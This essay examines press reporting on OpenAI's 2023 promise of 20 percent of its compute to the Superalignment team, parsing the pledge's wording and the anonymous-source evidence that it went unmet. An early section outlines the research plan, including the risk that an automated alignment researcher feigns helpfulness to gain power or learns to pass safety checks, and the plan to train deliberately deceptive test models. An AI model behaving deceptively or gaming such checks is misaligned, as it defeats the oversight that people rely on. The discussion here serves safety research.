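# Press reporting on OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power to the Superalignment team

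## The Superalignment team and why it needed computing power

The Superalignment team was a research group that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work on the unsolved problem of how to keep control of AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Ten months later, in May 2024, OpenAI broke up the team, whose two leaders had resigned. On 21 May, Fortune magazine published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), an article by its AI editor, Jeremy Kahn. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn, on condition of anonymity, that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

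Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how good that evidence is and partly on what the promise meant. Knowing why computing power matters to an AI company and what this team wanted it for makes both questions easier to follow.

### Compute and who gets it

"Compute" is the field's word for the computing power used to train AI models and to run them, for example when a chatbot answers a question. Most of it comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs, specialised chips that AI companies buy or rent by the thousand. Compute is often measured in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they are used, so a job that occupies 1,000 GPUs for ten days uses 240,000 GPU-hours. Research also needs compute, because testing an idea about large models generally means training or running them, often many times with small changes.

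A company has a limited number of GPUs, and a GPU running one team's job can't run another's at the same time. According to Kahn, OpenAI budgeted its compute by reassessing allocations every quarter, and between rounds researchers could ask for extra capacity, which they called "flex" compute. The Superalignment team was therefore competing with colleagues who were training the next model and with products customers were already using. Those colleagues had a strong claim to the GPUs. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, wrote that chief executive Sam Altman was prepared to burn billions of dollars a year, and that the company had to keep producing results ahead of rivals such as Google so that investors would keep funding it.

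A share of compute reveals more about a lab's priorities than a statement that safety matters, because GPUs reserved for one team are unavailable to the others. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discussed the figure in the summer of 2023 in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Daniel Filan. Filan asked why it was 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike answered that OpenAI wanted a number large enough to show it was serious, but that people could fairly question whether the company would manage a much larger one, given how much compute its frontier models (the most capable ones) needed.

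Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describe a credible signal as a pledge that its maker can't break without political, reputational or financial loss. A compute pledge fits this description, and keeping it also means giving up GPUs. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI had incurred neither loss.

Low use of compute alone would not prove that OpenAI had neglected the team. A team can fall short of its share because it has no good experiments ready, and Leike told Filan that the team had a lot of work to do before it knew how to use so much compute wisely. It might even turn out to need much less. Refused requests for compute, if Kahn's sources were right about them, are much harder to explain in these ways.

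### The problem and the plan

"Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI applied the word to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. The company wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet had a way to steer or control it. The new team's goal was to solve the core technical part of this problem in four years.

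Leike explained the difficulty to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, about two weeks after the announcement. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person picks the best of several answers from a model and the model learns from those choices. This works as long as the person can tell which answer is better. But if a future model wrote a whole codebase and hid a flaw in it that no reviewer would spot, the reviewer would approve the code, and the training would reward the model for hiding the flaw.

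The team did not expect to find the whole answer by hand, so it wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", meaning an AI system that could do the team's own kind of work, and run it at enormous scale. Leike told Filan that he pictured AI taking over the work one type of task at a time. Automation is attractive because if AI does 99 percent of the work, the same number of people can get through about 100 times as much, and at 99.9 percent about 1,000 times. The first such system would work out how to align a somewhat better version of itself, not a superintelligence, and that version would do the same for the next.

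The obvious worry is that one has to trust the automated researcher. A system that was only pretending to help could propose techniques that gave it more power. Much of the research plan was about telling an honest system from a dishonest one:

- For training, the team would use AI to help people judge AI, an approach called scalable oversight. One model writes some code, a second writes a critique of it, and a person checks whether the bug in the critique is real, which is easier than finding the bug unaided. The team would also study generalisation, meaning how a model that has learned from tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.
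- For checking the result, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and look inside the model for signs of deception. It had to keep these checks separate from the training, or the model might simply learn to pass them.
- To test the whole process, the team would deliberately train deceptive models, with some harmless goal, and see whether its methods caught them.

Nearly all of this was supposed to work better with more compute. The team could generate many critiques and keep the best, or automate the search inside a model. Earlier in 2023, for example, Leike and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to write an explanation for every neuron (a small unit of computation) in the much older GPT-2. Leike admitted that the explanations weren't very good, but the method could run across an entire network, which takes a lot of GPUs if the network is large. The automated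 researcher was the extreme case, since buying more GPUs would amount to hiring more researchers. Leike described the strategy as a way to "turn compute into alignment" and gave this as the reason for the 20 percent commitment.

He also told Wiblin that the most prominent advances in AI over the previous decade had mostly come from simple ideas and a lot of compute, and that he expected the same to hold, to some extent, for alignment. But he added that none of the existing alignment methods was ready to run at scale.

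The plan relied much more on increasing computing power than on hiring people. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put OpenAI's scalable alignment team, the Superalignment team's predecessor, at about seven researchers in a company of about 400. Leike told Filan that the new team had around 20 people, might have 30 by the end of 2023, and would probably never exceed a hundred.

Leike wanted to know within two years which techniques would work, to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three, and to work on superintelligence itself in the fourth year, which would end in mid-2027. He said the team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not smart enough to help much. On that schedule, the team would presumably have needed the most GPUs towards the end, so the plan did not obviously require the full 20 percent in the first few months. The team did need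 enough for experiments, however, and by May 2024 Leike was complaining publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

### From the announcement to the Fortune report

The main events ran as follows.

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team, its four-year goal and the 20 percent pledge.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman. Sutskever, a board member, votes for the dismissal and delivers the news. The staff rebel, Altman returns within days, and Sutskever leaves the board.
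- December 2023: The team publishes its best-known paper, on experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. This came out of the work on generalisation.
- 14 May 2024: Sutskever and Leike resign.
- 17 May 2024: Leike publishes his criticisms of OpenAI, and news spreads that the team no longer exists.
- 21 May 2024: Fortune publishes Kahn's report.

Kahn mistakenly dated Leike's resignation to Friday 17 May, two days after Sutskever's, though the error has no bearing on the computing power. Hetzner's article, which Fortune ran on Wednesday 15 May, already quoted Leike's post from the day before, "I resigned." Leike gave his reasons on the Friday. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached "a breaking point" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

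The board crisis left the team without Sutskever, its most powerful member. Kahn's sources said that he never came back to work after Altman's return and played no further part in directing the research. They also said that no other member had the standing inside OpenAI to argue successfully for the team's compute.

OpenAI described the end of the team as a reorganisation, saying it had begun "weeks ago" to integrate the work more deeply with its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). About 25 people moved to other jobs in the company. OpenAI had other safety staff, including a preparedness team dating from October 2023. That team studied possible catastrophic risks from AI systems (Daily Maverick, 2024), but the Superalignment team had looked furthest ahead.

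### How people took the pledge in 2023

Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, responded a day after the announcement. In *Links For July 2023* (2023), posted on 6 July, he called it "strong evidence that they really care about alignment", because "this is more resources than would be worth spending on a posture". This reasoning about costly signals is sound provided the resources get spent, but Alexander treated the promise as though OpenAI had already spent them.

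Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who worried a lot about superintelligence, first reacted on Twitter with "That's awesome", and pointed out that OpenAI had chosen to expose itself to accusations of missing its own standard. But he was critical of the larger project, and later that month he wrote an opinion piece for The Information, a technology news site, headlined "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead".

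The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Shapira's tweet in a round-up of reactions, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, which also records an argument over whether the pledge signalled anything. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, thought that such a specific commitment of resources was a strong signal. Oliver Habryka, from the same community, disagreed. He argued that companies need to steer their models better to sell them, so spending money on steering is just good business. Ladish conceded that it depended on what the team actually did. If OpenAI was relabelling the ordinary training of chatbots, the pledge would commit it to little that it wasn't already doing. Leike then said that some of the work would be useful commercially but that most of it probably wouldn't. Habryka replied that he was glad to hear it but did not trust Leike enough to take him at his word.

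Others criticised the plan. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, summarised it as building a human-level AI and then telling it to solve alignment. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thought the danger overblown, objected that one doesn't "solve" safety for AI any more than for turbojets, and that engineers achieve it by continual refinement. Geoffrey Miller wanted OpenAI to make a binding promise to abandon its work on more capable AI if the team failed, and said that without one the safety talk was "vacuous PR". Mowshowitz was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan but delighted by the amount of compute, which he thought was far more than anyone had expected.

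The critics doubted OpenAI's motives and its research strategy, and some doubted that anyone should be building such systems, but they mostly assumed that the team would get the GPUs. Mowshowitz came closest to anticipating the later trouble. He thought the pledge was strong evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, as long as the resources actually went to superalignment.

One of Wiblin's listeners questioned the size of the promise. The listener suggested that OpenAI might be raising its spending on alignment while raising its spending on more powerful models much faster, and that 20 percent of the compute secured so far could look small beside what the company would own in a few years. Leike said the pledge should instead be compared with what OpenAI had been putting into alignment before, and that it was much more than a threefold increase. He also pointed out that "nobody forced them to" make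 the commitment.

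## Working out what OpenAI promised

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the same blog post, and the slight differences in wording affect who should have received the compute and by when. Leike also explained the pledge in two long interviews that summer, clarifying some of what the post left unclear.

In the shorter version, in the summary at the top, OpenAI wrote that to solve the problem within four years, it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the longer version, under the heading "The new team", it again committed a fifth of the compute it had secured so far, but added the words "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected "many teams to contribute", some by developing methods and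 others by scaling them up for use.

### Who would get the compute

Someone who read only the summary would probably think OpenAI promised the compute to the Superalignment team (the "team reading"), because "this effort" comes straight after the team and the names of its leaders. The longer version suggests that OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, whichever of its teams did the work (the "problem reading").

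Suppose the Superalignment team found a better way for AI critics to spot flaws in code, and a separate engineering team then spent a million GPU-hours applying it to a much larger model. Those hours would count towards the 20 percent under the problem reading but not under the team reading. Under the team reading, OpenAI would still owe the Superalignment team its full share.

Leike described much the same situation on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode released in August 2023. Wiblin read out the summary and suggested that such a new team might have about the most compute per person anywhere. Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He said his own team might develop some methods, and another team good at scaling things up might then "actually spend a lot of it".

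Leike had made the same distinction more hastily in July, in his interview with Filan. He first said that OpenAI was committing the compute "to this effort", then corrected himself: "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". A mid-sentence correction is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with what he told Wiblin at greater length. Both interviews took place months before the dispute, so OpenAI can't have invented the reading that the compute was promised to the problem rather than the team as an excuse after Fortune's report. Leike also co-led the team, so he had more reason than most people to claim the compute for it.

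Some remarks from the launch suggest that the compute was meant for the team itself. Nat McAleese, a member of the team, wrote on Twitter that "20% of all of OpenAI's compute" came to a huge number of GPUs "per person", in a thread that Mowshowitz reproduced. That only makes sense if the team is getting the GPUs. In his launch post, Leike committed the compute "towards this goal", which fits the reading that it was meant for the problem, but he also invited people to join in researching "how to best spend this compute". Someone applying for a job could reasonably have expected the team to use most of the compute.

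### What "secured to date" included

Leike told both interviewers that compute "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time, plus everything it had ordered. A chip ordered in June 2023 and received in 2024 would therefore count towards the total of which OpenAI promised 20 percent, but one first ordered in September 2023 would not. Leike described the total to Wiblin as "a fucktonne" but didn't put a number on it.

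In his other answers, Leike also spoke of the promise as a fixed amount. Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to roughly the same proportion as it acquired more compute, and Leike said "it depends how things go". If the team turned out to need a lot more, it would "have to go back and ask for more". Wiblin asked what would happen if the team used up its 20 percent. Leike was "pretty confident" that a good plan would win it extra compute, and added that if solving the problem only took more GPUs, "we've mostly won". If OpenAI had promised a fifth of whatever compute it owned at any given time, the allocation would have grown without anyone having to ask.

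Mowshowitz pointed out within days of the announcement that 20 percent of the compute secured to date was different from 20 percent of future compute, because OpenAI's supply was bound to grow. A commenter on his essay thought the gap might be smaller, taking the pledge to mean 20 percent of all the compute OpenAI would have over the next four years, unless it ended up with more than it was then projecting.

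This reading has some merit because the secured compute included orders. If OpenAI had already ordered nearly everything it would use until 2027, a fifth of the secured compute would be close to a fifth of the total. But this depends on how far ahead OpenAI had bought, and the announcement contained no figures. The commenter also excludes compute beyond the company's projections, so even on this reading the promise didn't automatically grow with OpenAI.

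Leike preferred to compare the promise with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which is a fair way to judge whether alignment researchers were better off than before. The comparison is less useful for answering Wiblin's sceptical listener, who had asked about spending on capabilities, the work of making models more powerful. OpenAI could keep a promise of 20 percent of a fixed amount of compute in full while alignment's share of its total compute fell every year.

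On Twitter he also called the pledge "the largest investment in alignment ever made" and said it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. He told Filan, a little more cautiously, that it was "plausible" that the commitment exceeded all other investments combined. Outsiders couldn't check either claim because they didn't know the total that the 20 percent was based on.

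### What OpenAI left undefined

OpenAI didn't name a unit of measurement. Twenty percent of the secured compute could mean a fifth of the chips or a fifth of the GPU-hours those chips would provide. If the base were 10,000 GPUs, OpenAI could reserve 2,000 of them for alignment for four years, or it could give researchers a budget of GPU-hours to use as needed. Measuring in dollars would give another answer, because newer chips cost more and do more work per hour. An insider told Fortune (2024) that there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent.

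OpenAI didn't set a yearly schedule either. "Over the next four years" has to describe when it would devote the compute, because it couldn't already have secured compute in years that hadn't happened yet. The company therefore had until mid-2027, but it didn't commit to any particular amount in 2023 or 2024. The wording would allow equal yearly portions, or a small amount at first and most of it in the final year. The summary gives four years only as the deadline for solving the problem.

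"Dedicating" is also ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI would spend the compute on alignment, or only that the compute would be available to researchers who needed it. Leike seems to have meant the second. He told Filan that the commitment gave his team the message "Yes, there will be compute to do this", and he accepted that they might not need all of it. If that reading is right, OpenAI could keep the promise without using all the compute, provided it didn't turn down well-prepared requests.

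It is harder to tell which work counted towards the 20 percent. OpenAI didn't define it, but wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. Leike told Wiblin that work on jailbreaks (tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its rules) and on monitoring for abuse would continue as part of the ChatGPT product. He told Filan that aligning current models had become a large project that probably involved more than a hundred people. If OpenAI could have counted all of that work, it might have met much of the 20 percent commitment without doing anything new.

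It isn't always clear what would count toward the 20 percent, though. Leike expected his team's methods to help align GPT-5, OpenAI's planned next model, and wanted to use that to test whether the research was any good. OpenAI's mention of scaling methods up to deployment suggests that if engineers used one of those methods while training GPT-5, some of the computing time might count.

The automated alignment researcher leaves room for a much bigger dispute. Building one requires a model clever enough to do research. Leike told Filan that he wasn't working on that part himself and expected other people to achieve it, perhaps by training a much larger model. That would take a great deal of compute, which OpenAI could have counted as alignment compute on the grounds that the automated researcher needed the model. Nothing in the announcement expressly forbade this, but it would have made the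 pledge close to meaningless, since OpenAI was going to train larger models anyway. Mowshowitz had a related worry that the research plan might be "capabilities in disguise".

Finally, OpenAI didn't appoint anyone to check its compliance or promise to publish how much compute it had used. It was more forthcoming about the research goal, saying in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it had done so. Leike told Filan that if the team missed its four-year goal, "we have to tell the public". He also thought that people outside the company should audit AI systems, because it's "so easy to convince yourself" of what you want to believe. The same argument applies to a compute budget. Without an outside check, only the company itself or people willing to talk about its internal allocations could tell the public whether OpenAI was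 keeping the pledge.

### How the first reports put it

Journalists condensed the pledge into a sentence, and soon left parts of it out. The closest paraphrase was in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), published the day after the announcement. It kept the base for the 20 percent and the four-year period, said the compute was for "this pursuit", and quoted OpenAI's sentence about many teams. But it also said the team's work would "revolve around improving the safety of current models like ChatGPT", whereas OpenAI had written that the team's work was in addition to those efforts. Someone relying on the article would know how much compute OpenAI had promised but misunderstand what counted as keeping the promise.

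Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* said the company was dedicating "20 percent of its currently secured compute power to the initiative". This keeps the base for the percentage but omits the four years, and "the initiative" is as vague as OpenAI's own "this effort". The Decoder's *Superalignment* wrote "20% of today's secured computing power to this goal", and mentioned the four years only as the deadline for solving the problem. Both paraphrase OpenAI's summary fairly but miss what is in the longer version.

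The South China Morning Post carried a Reuters story, *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*. The headline said the mission would take "a fifth of OpenAI's compute power", without indicating that the base was limited. The article was more accurate about the recipient, because it said the compute would go to solving the problem and introduced the Superalignment team separately. But it described the base as the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". It left out the words "to date", so a reader could easily think the base included everything OpenAI would acquire by 2027.

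Wiblin's recorded introduction was even less precise. He told listeners that OpenAI would be giving "over 20% of their computational resources" to the Superalignment project. OpenAI had promised 20 percent, not more, and only of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. But a few minutes later he read out OpenAI's summary word for word and pressed Leike on what it meant, so anyone who kept listening got a much better account.

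| Source | Base | Four years for the compute | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIwire | Kept | Kept | The problem |
| Engadget | Kept | Lost | Unclear |
| The Decoder | Kept | Lost | The problem |
| South China Morning Post, headline | Lost | Lost | The problem |
| South China Morning Post, article | Blurred | Kept | The problem |
| Wiblin, introduction | Lost | Lost | The project |

Other writers stated outright that the computing power was for the team. Crouse (2023) wrote in *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI* that the team would devote 20 percent of "OpenAI's total compute power" to its automated researcher. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI risk, described the team in its newsletter *AISN 14* as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". In an opinion piece for The Information, Shapira described the company as dedicating "20% of its compute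 resources to its superalignment team".

All three also dropped the words that limited the pledge to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Together, the two changes made the promise sound more demanding than it was. A fifth of all OpenAI's computing power is more than a fifth of what it had secured by then, and a promise to one team is harder to keep than one that several teams can help fulfil. The writers aren't solely to blame. McAleese had used the phrase "all of OpenAI's compute", and Leike himself sometimes shortened the pledge to "20% of compute". The short version was easier to remember and made OpenAI look more generous.

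### Which readings fit the text

The words "to date" limit the promise to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured when it made it. A critic who takes 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had in 2025 is holding the company to a promise it didn't make, even though the original amount may look small by comparison. The promise also doesn't fit a company-wide reading in which any safety work counts, because OpenAI said the compute was for superintelligence alignment and listed its other safety work separately.

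The choice between the team reading and the problem reading is closer, but the problem reading is better because it fits both versions of the pledge. In the summary, OpenAI presents the new team and the compute as two steps towards solving the problem, so "this effort" can refer to the whole undertaking. The team reading is a natural reading of the summary, but it is hard to reconcile with the sentence about many teams, and Leike rejected it.

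The two readings may have differed little in practice at first. The Superalignment team had taken over from the scalable alignment team, so it was presumably doing most of the company's work on superintelligence alignment in 2023. Other teams would need large amounts of compute for that work only once there were methods worth scaling up, and by Leike's account there weren't any yet. So if the Superalignment team was getting very little compute, OpenAI could show that it was on track to keep its promise only by pointing to another team that was using a lot of compute on the same problem, or to a firm plan to use much more before mid-2027.

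## Confirming in May 2024 that the compute was not delivered

For ten months, people outside OpenAI could not tell whether the Superalignment team was getting its compute. When the team published its best-known paper in December 2023, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) repeated the July promise that the team would have access to 20 percent of the capacity OpenAI had secured. The article did not question whether OpenAI was keeping that promise.

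OpenAI's usage records could have shown whether the Superalignment team received the promised compute, but nobody published them. Reporters had to rely on people who would have noticed if the compute had arrived. Over five days in May 2024, that testimony grew from a brief complaint by Leike to a fairly detailed account from about six insiders.

### Leike's complaint

Leike had announced his resignation on Tuesday 14 May in two words, which left outsiders guessing at his reasons. Arthur Breitman suggested, with what he said was low confidence, that OpenAI's priorities had shifted and that some teams weren't getting staff or GPUs. Mowshowitz collected his guess and many others in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024).

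On Friday 17 May, Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. Most were about OpenAI's priorities. He wanted the company to spend much more of its "bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models, on subjects including security, monitoring, alignment and societal impact. He mentioned compute once, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had "sometimes" struggled for compute, so the research was getting harder to do.

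Leike didn't give a percentage or mention the pledge. His complaint alone is compatible with OpenAI having fully kept its promise, since a team with a fifth of the July 2023 compute could still run short in a busy month. He had told Wiblin the summer before that he might one day need more than the 20 percent. His complaint also covered only "the past few months", not the summer and early autumn of 2023.

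Some writers read more into the posts. The Decoder recalled the pledge and added, "Apparently, that promise was not kept." The suspicion was reasonable and worded as one. But the article also said Leike had asked for more "computing bandwidth". He had written only "bandwidth", which in an office usually means people's time and attention, and several items on his list, such as confidentiality, hardly need GPUs. Mowshowitz summarised Leike as asserting that OpenAI had dishonoured its explicit compute commitments, which Leike may well have believed but had not written.

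Leike signed the posts, which gives them one advantage over everything that came after them that month. He had led the team and described himself as an executive of the company, so he was in a position to know what had happened to the team's requests for compute. By Friday evening the public had good evidence that the team had sometimes been short of compute, but none showing how large the shortage was.

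### One person from the team

Within about a day, Kyle Wiggers of the technology news site TechCrunch had his own source, an unnamed person from the team. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Wiggers wrote that OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the company's compute, but that "requests for a fraction of that compute were often denied", and that this kept the team from doing its work.

Leike's complaint left open the possibility that his team had its 20 percent and wanted more. Wiggers reported that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for "a fraction of that", meaning less than the promised amount. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running record of the week's news on the forum LessWrong, quotes the same sentence but replaces "a fraction of that" with an ellipsis. Without those words, the sentence means only that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for compute,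 which is probably true of most teams at any lab with a limited supply.

Even the full sentence doesn't show how much compute the team had. "Often" allows that some requests succeeded, and a team that already had 15 percent could have asked for another 3 and been refused. One person's account of refused requests is too little evidence for Mowshowitz's claim that TechCrunch "confirms" OpenAI's failure to honour its commitments.

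One unnamed person is weak evidence for a serious accusation. According to the Free Speech Center, the news agency AP calls for a second source to corroborate a confidential one, though it allows exceptions. Leike's posts partly corroborated TechCrunch's source. He wrote that the team had been short of compute, but did not mention refusals or the 20 percent.

### What Fortune's sources told Kahn

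Kahn's article in Fortune, published on Tuesday 21 May, supplied most of the missing information. It contains around ten claims about the team and its compute, attributed to varying numbers of people. Kahn usually indicated how many, but in places he wrote only "the sources".

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The team never had anything close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023 | All of Kahn's sources, about six |
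| It got far less than that, through the regular budget that OpenAI reassessed each quarter | About six |
| Senior staff routinely rejected its requests for flex compute | "These sources" |
| Bob McGrew told the team about the rejections | "The sources" |
| Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions | "The sources" |
| OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent | One |
| The shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas | One, apparently the same person |
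| Access to compute got worse after the board crisis of November 2023 | Five |
| The problems had existed from the beginning | One |
| Sutskever had no part in directing the team after that November | "Sources familiar with the team's work" |

Kahn worded the central claim in more than one way. The headline has OpenAI promising "20% of its computing power", without limiting the total to compute secured by a certain date. In the article, Kahn wrote that all his sources had confirmed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured "as of July 2023". This second version is the one to rely on, because it uses the base that OpenAI named and has the most sources.

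Team members were better placed to know about McGrew's role than Murati's. Anyone who had asked for compute would know whether McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, was the one who brought the bad news. Murati, the chief technology officer, is said to have helped make the decisions, presumably in conversations that most of the team didn't attend. Kahn didn't say whether a source was in the room or heard about her role from McGrew or Leike, so the claim about Murati deserves a little less confidence.

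The complaint about metrics came from one person, who said the team had been left to wonder, for example, whether OpenAI meant "20% each year for four years", 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The last example was a schedule the source imagined, not a report of what the team had received. It is unrelated to the figure of around 1 to 2 percent that the New Yorker later reported and Tech Brew repeated.

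The claim that the shortage damaged the research has less support than the claim that there was a shortage. Kahn attributed it to a single source and didn't describe any project that the team had to drop. The team clearly had enough compute for some work, since it had published the December paper and Leike promised in his farewell posts that more was "coming out soon".

### Why the refusals matter

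If Kahn's sources had told him only that the team never got its 20 percent, they could easily have been wrong, because the compute might have been set aside in a budget that nobody had told them about.

People are much less likely to be mistaken about having asked a vice president for GPUs and been refused, especially if it happened repeatedly. Refusals also rule out a simple lack of demand as the reason the compute was not delivered.

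Kahn's sources said that the team's regular budget was far below 20 percent and that OpenAI routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Together, these claims are much harder to explain innocently than either would be alone. OpenAI could have answered a complaint about flex requests alone by saying that flex compute was a bonus on top of the 20 percent in the regular budget, and a complaint about the regular budget alone by saying that the team could request the rest.

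Details like these also make a story easier to disprove if it is false. Quarterly budget meetings and requests for GPUs normally leave emails, spreadsheets and minutes that OpenAI could have used to rebut the account. Kahn named McGrew and Murati, who could have denied it, but neither they nor OpenAI responded to his questions.

The refusals may have been reasonable. Kahn didn't report how often other teams' flex requests failed. If the people training the next model were refused just as often, the rejections might reflect a general shortage of GPUs more than the standing of alignment research. He also gave no reasons for the refusals. The executives may have thought some of the proposed experiments weren't worth the chips, though the researchers who proposed them would probably disagree.

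A general shortage of GPUs would be a weak defence, because OpenAI promised the 20 percent in advance to spare alignment research some of the competition for them. If the team had to compete on the same terms as everyone else, and usually lost, the pledge did little to help it. It is harder to rule out that the team's requests were poor without seeing them, but that would have to explain repeated refusals to a team OpenAI had called its chief basic research bet.

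### The disagreement over timing

Five of Kahn's sources backed Leike's account and said that the problems got worse after the board dismissed Altman and then lost the fight over his return. One disputed this and said that the team had been short of compute from the start. That source seems to have been one of the original half-dozen, since the two counts add up to six.

The two accounts are closer than they appear. Saying that things got worse implies that they were already less than perfect, and all the sources agreed that the team had never been near 20 percent, including in the months before November. They differed over how bad the early period was. Leike's phrase "the past few months" fits the majority's account, although he may have been writing only about the period that led him to resign.

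This kind of disagreement is normal among honest witnesses. William Paley, an English clergyman who defended the Gospels against the charge that they contradict one another, wrote in 1794 that human testimony usually shows "substantial truth under circumstantial variety". He thought that witnesses who agree too closely invite the suspicion that they planned their accounts. Paley was arguing for a cause, and his principle doesn't make every contradiction a point in a story's favour, but it applies reasonably well here. Six people who had coordinated their accounts would probably have agreed on when the trouble began, and Kahn could have made the article neater by leaving out the dissenter.

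The disagreement weakens the explanation that the team lacked compute because it had lost Sutskever's influence. If the dissenter was right, the team was already struggling when Sutskever was chief scientist, a board member and on good terms with the people who controlled the GPUs. Losing him could still have made things worse, but OpenAI would have been neglecting the pledge well before the dispute over Altman.

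Accounts of Sutskever's role also conflicted. Kahn acknowledged reports that Sutskever was still co-leading the team remotely, and a commenter on LessWrong believed that he had only stayed away from the office. Kahn's sources denied this, saying that Sutskever had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving. Members of a team of about 25 would probably know whether one of their two leaders was still directing them, so their account should carry more weight than that of outsiders.

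There is good evidence that the team was well short of the promised 20 percent throughout its ten months. There is also fairly good evidence that things got worse in the winter, but the evidence about why is rather weak.

### What the sources could have known

AP's guidance on anonymous sources allows information from an unnamed person who is credible and has "direct knowledge". Kahn described his sources as familiar with the team's work, which could mean members of the team, but also a manager or friend elsewhere in the company. Some must have been current employees, because they feared losing their jobs. If all six sources belonged to the team, Kahn had spoken to nearly a quarter of it.

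Even a member of the team might have known only one of the two numbers needed to calculate the percentage. Researchers can see how many GPUs their own jobs are using, but they also need the total for July 2023, which OpenAI never published and may not have told every researcher.

How much this matters depends on how far the team's share fell short of 20 percent. If the team was using 200 GPUs and its members believed that OpenAI had secured 10,000, they would put their share at 2 percent. The true share would be 20 percent only if the total were 1,000, and people who work at a company are unlikely to misjudge its main resource by a factor of ten. But if the team was using 1,500 GPUs, they would put their share at 15 percent, and a true total of 7,500 would make it 20 percent. Kahn's phrase "anything close to" suggests that the shortfall was large, but he gave no figure for the compute the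 team received, so his readers could not check its size.

If the sources forgot about chips on order, they underestimated OpenAI's total, and the team's real share was even lower than they thought. They would have understated the share if they compared the team's GPUs with everything the company had by the spring of 2024, when it presumably had more. Kahn specified July 2023, which makes that mistake less likely. But this part of the article is his paraphrase, so it isn't clear whether each source had the right total in mind or whether Kahn supplied the date and they agreed to it.

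Kahn also treated the pledge as a promise to the team. His sources could describe what the team got, but they were less well placed to know how much compute other groups at OpenAI might have been using for superintelligence alignment. That compute would also count if OpenAI promised the 20 percent to the problem rather than to the team. Kahn does not report any source mentioning such use.

Kahn cited no document to support any of this, such as a budget sheet, a rejected request or an email from McGrew. Readers can't credit him with evidence he didn't mention, though reporters sometimes see documents they can't describe without exposing a source.

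The Fortune and TechCrunch reports may also rest on fewer than seven independent sources. The person who spoke to TechCrunch may have been one of the six who spoke to Fortune. Those six may also have compared notes over many months of working together, so some of them could have been repeating a view that was common in the team. Quartz and other outlets that repeated Kahn's story didn't add any sources. Leike is the only witness whose identity the public can check, and he said that compute was short but not by how much.

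### A wrong date

One way to test an article that relies on unnamed people is to check its public details, and Kahn's article of 21 May gives the wrong date for Leike's resignation. On the day of Leike's long explanation, Goldman and Kahn (2024) wrote in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had resigned "just a couple of days after" Sutskever. They seem to have mistaken the explanation for the resignation itself, and Kahn then repeated the error in his own article.

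Other outlets got the timing right or nearly right. Semafor reported that Leike announced his departure hours after Sutskever. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dated the "I resigned" post to 15 May instead of 14 May. The difference may only reflect time zones, since late evening in California is already the next day in New York. Leike wrote that Friday that the previous day had been his last at the company.

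The mistake also affects the account of how the team ended. According to Kahn, Leike resigned on Friday and the company then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team. But The Information had reported that Wednesday that OpenAI's research team had absorbed Superalignment, and Axios quoted the company as saying the change had begun "weeks ago". Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI decided earlier and told the staff later.

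If OpenAI was already winding the team down in April, it may have refused some of the last requests for compute because the team was about to disappear, which is different from denying compute to a team it meant to keep. But this can't explain much, because five sources said the problem got worse the previous November, and the sixth placed the trouble even earlier.

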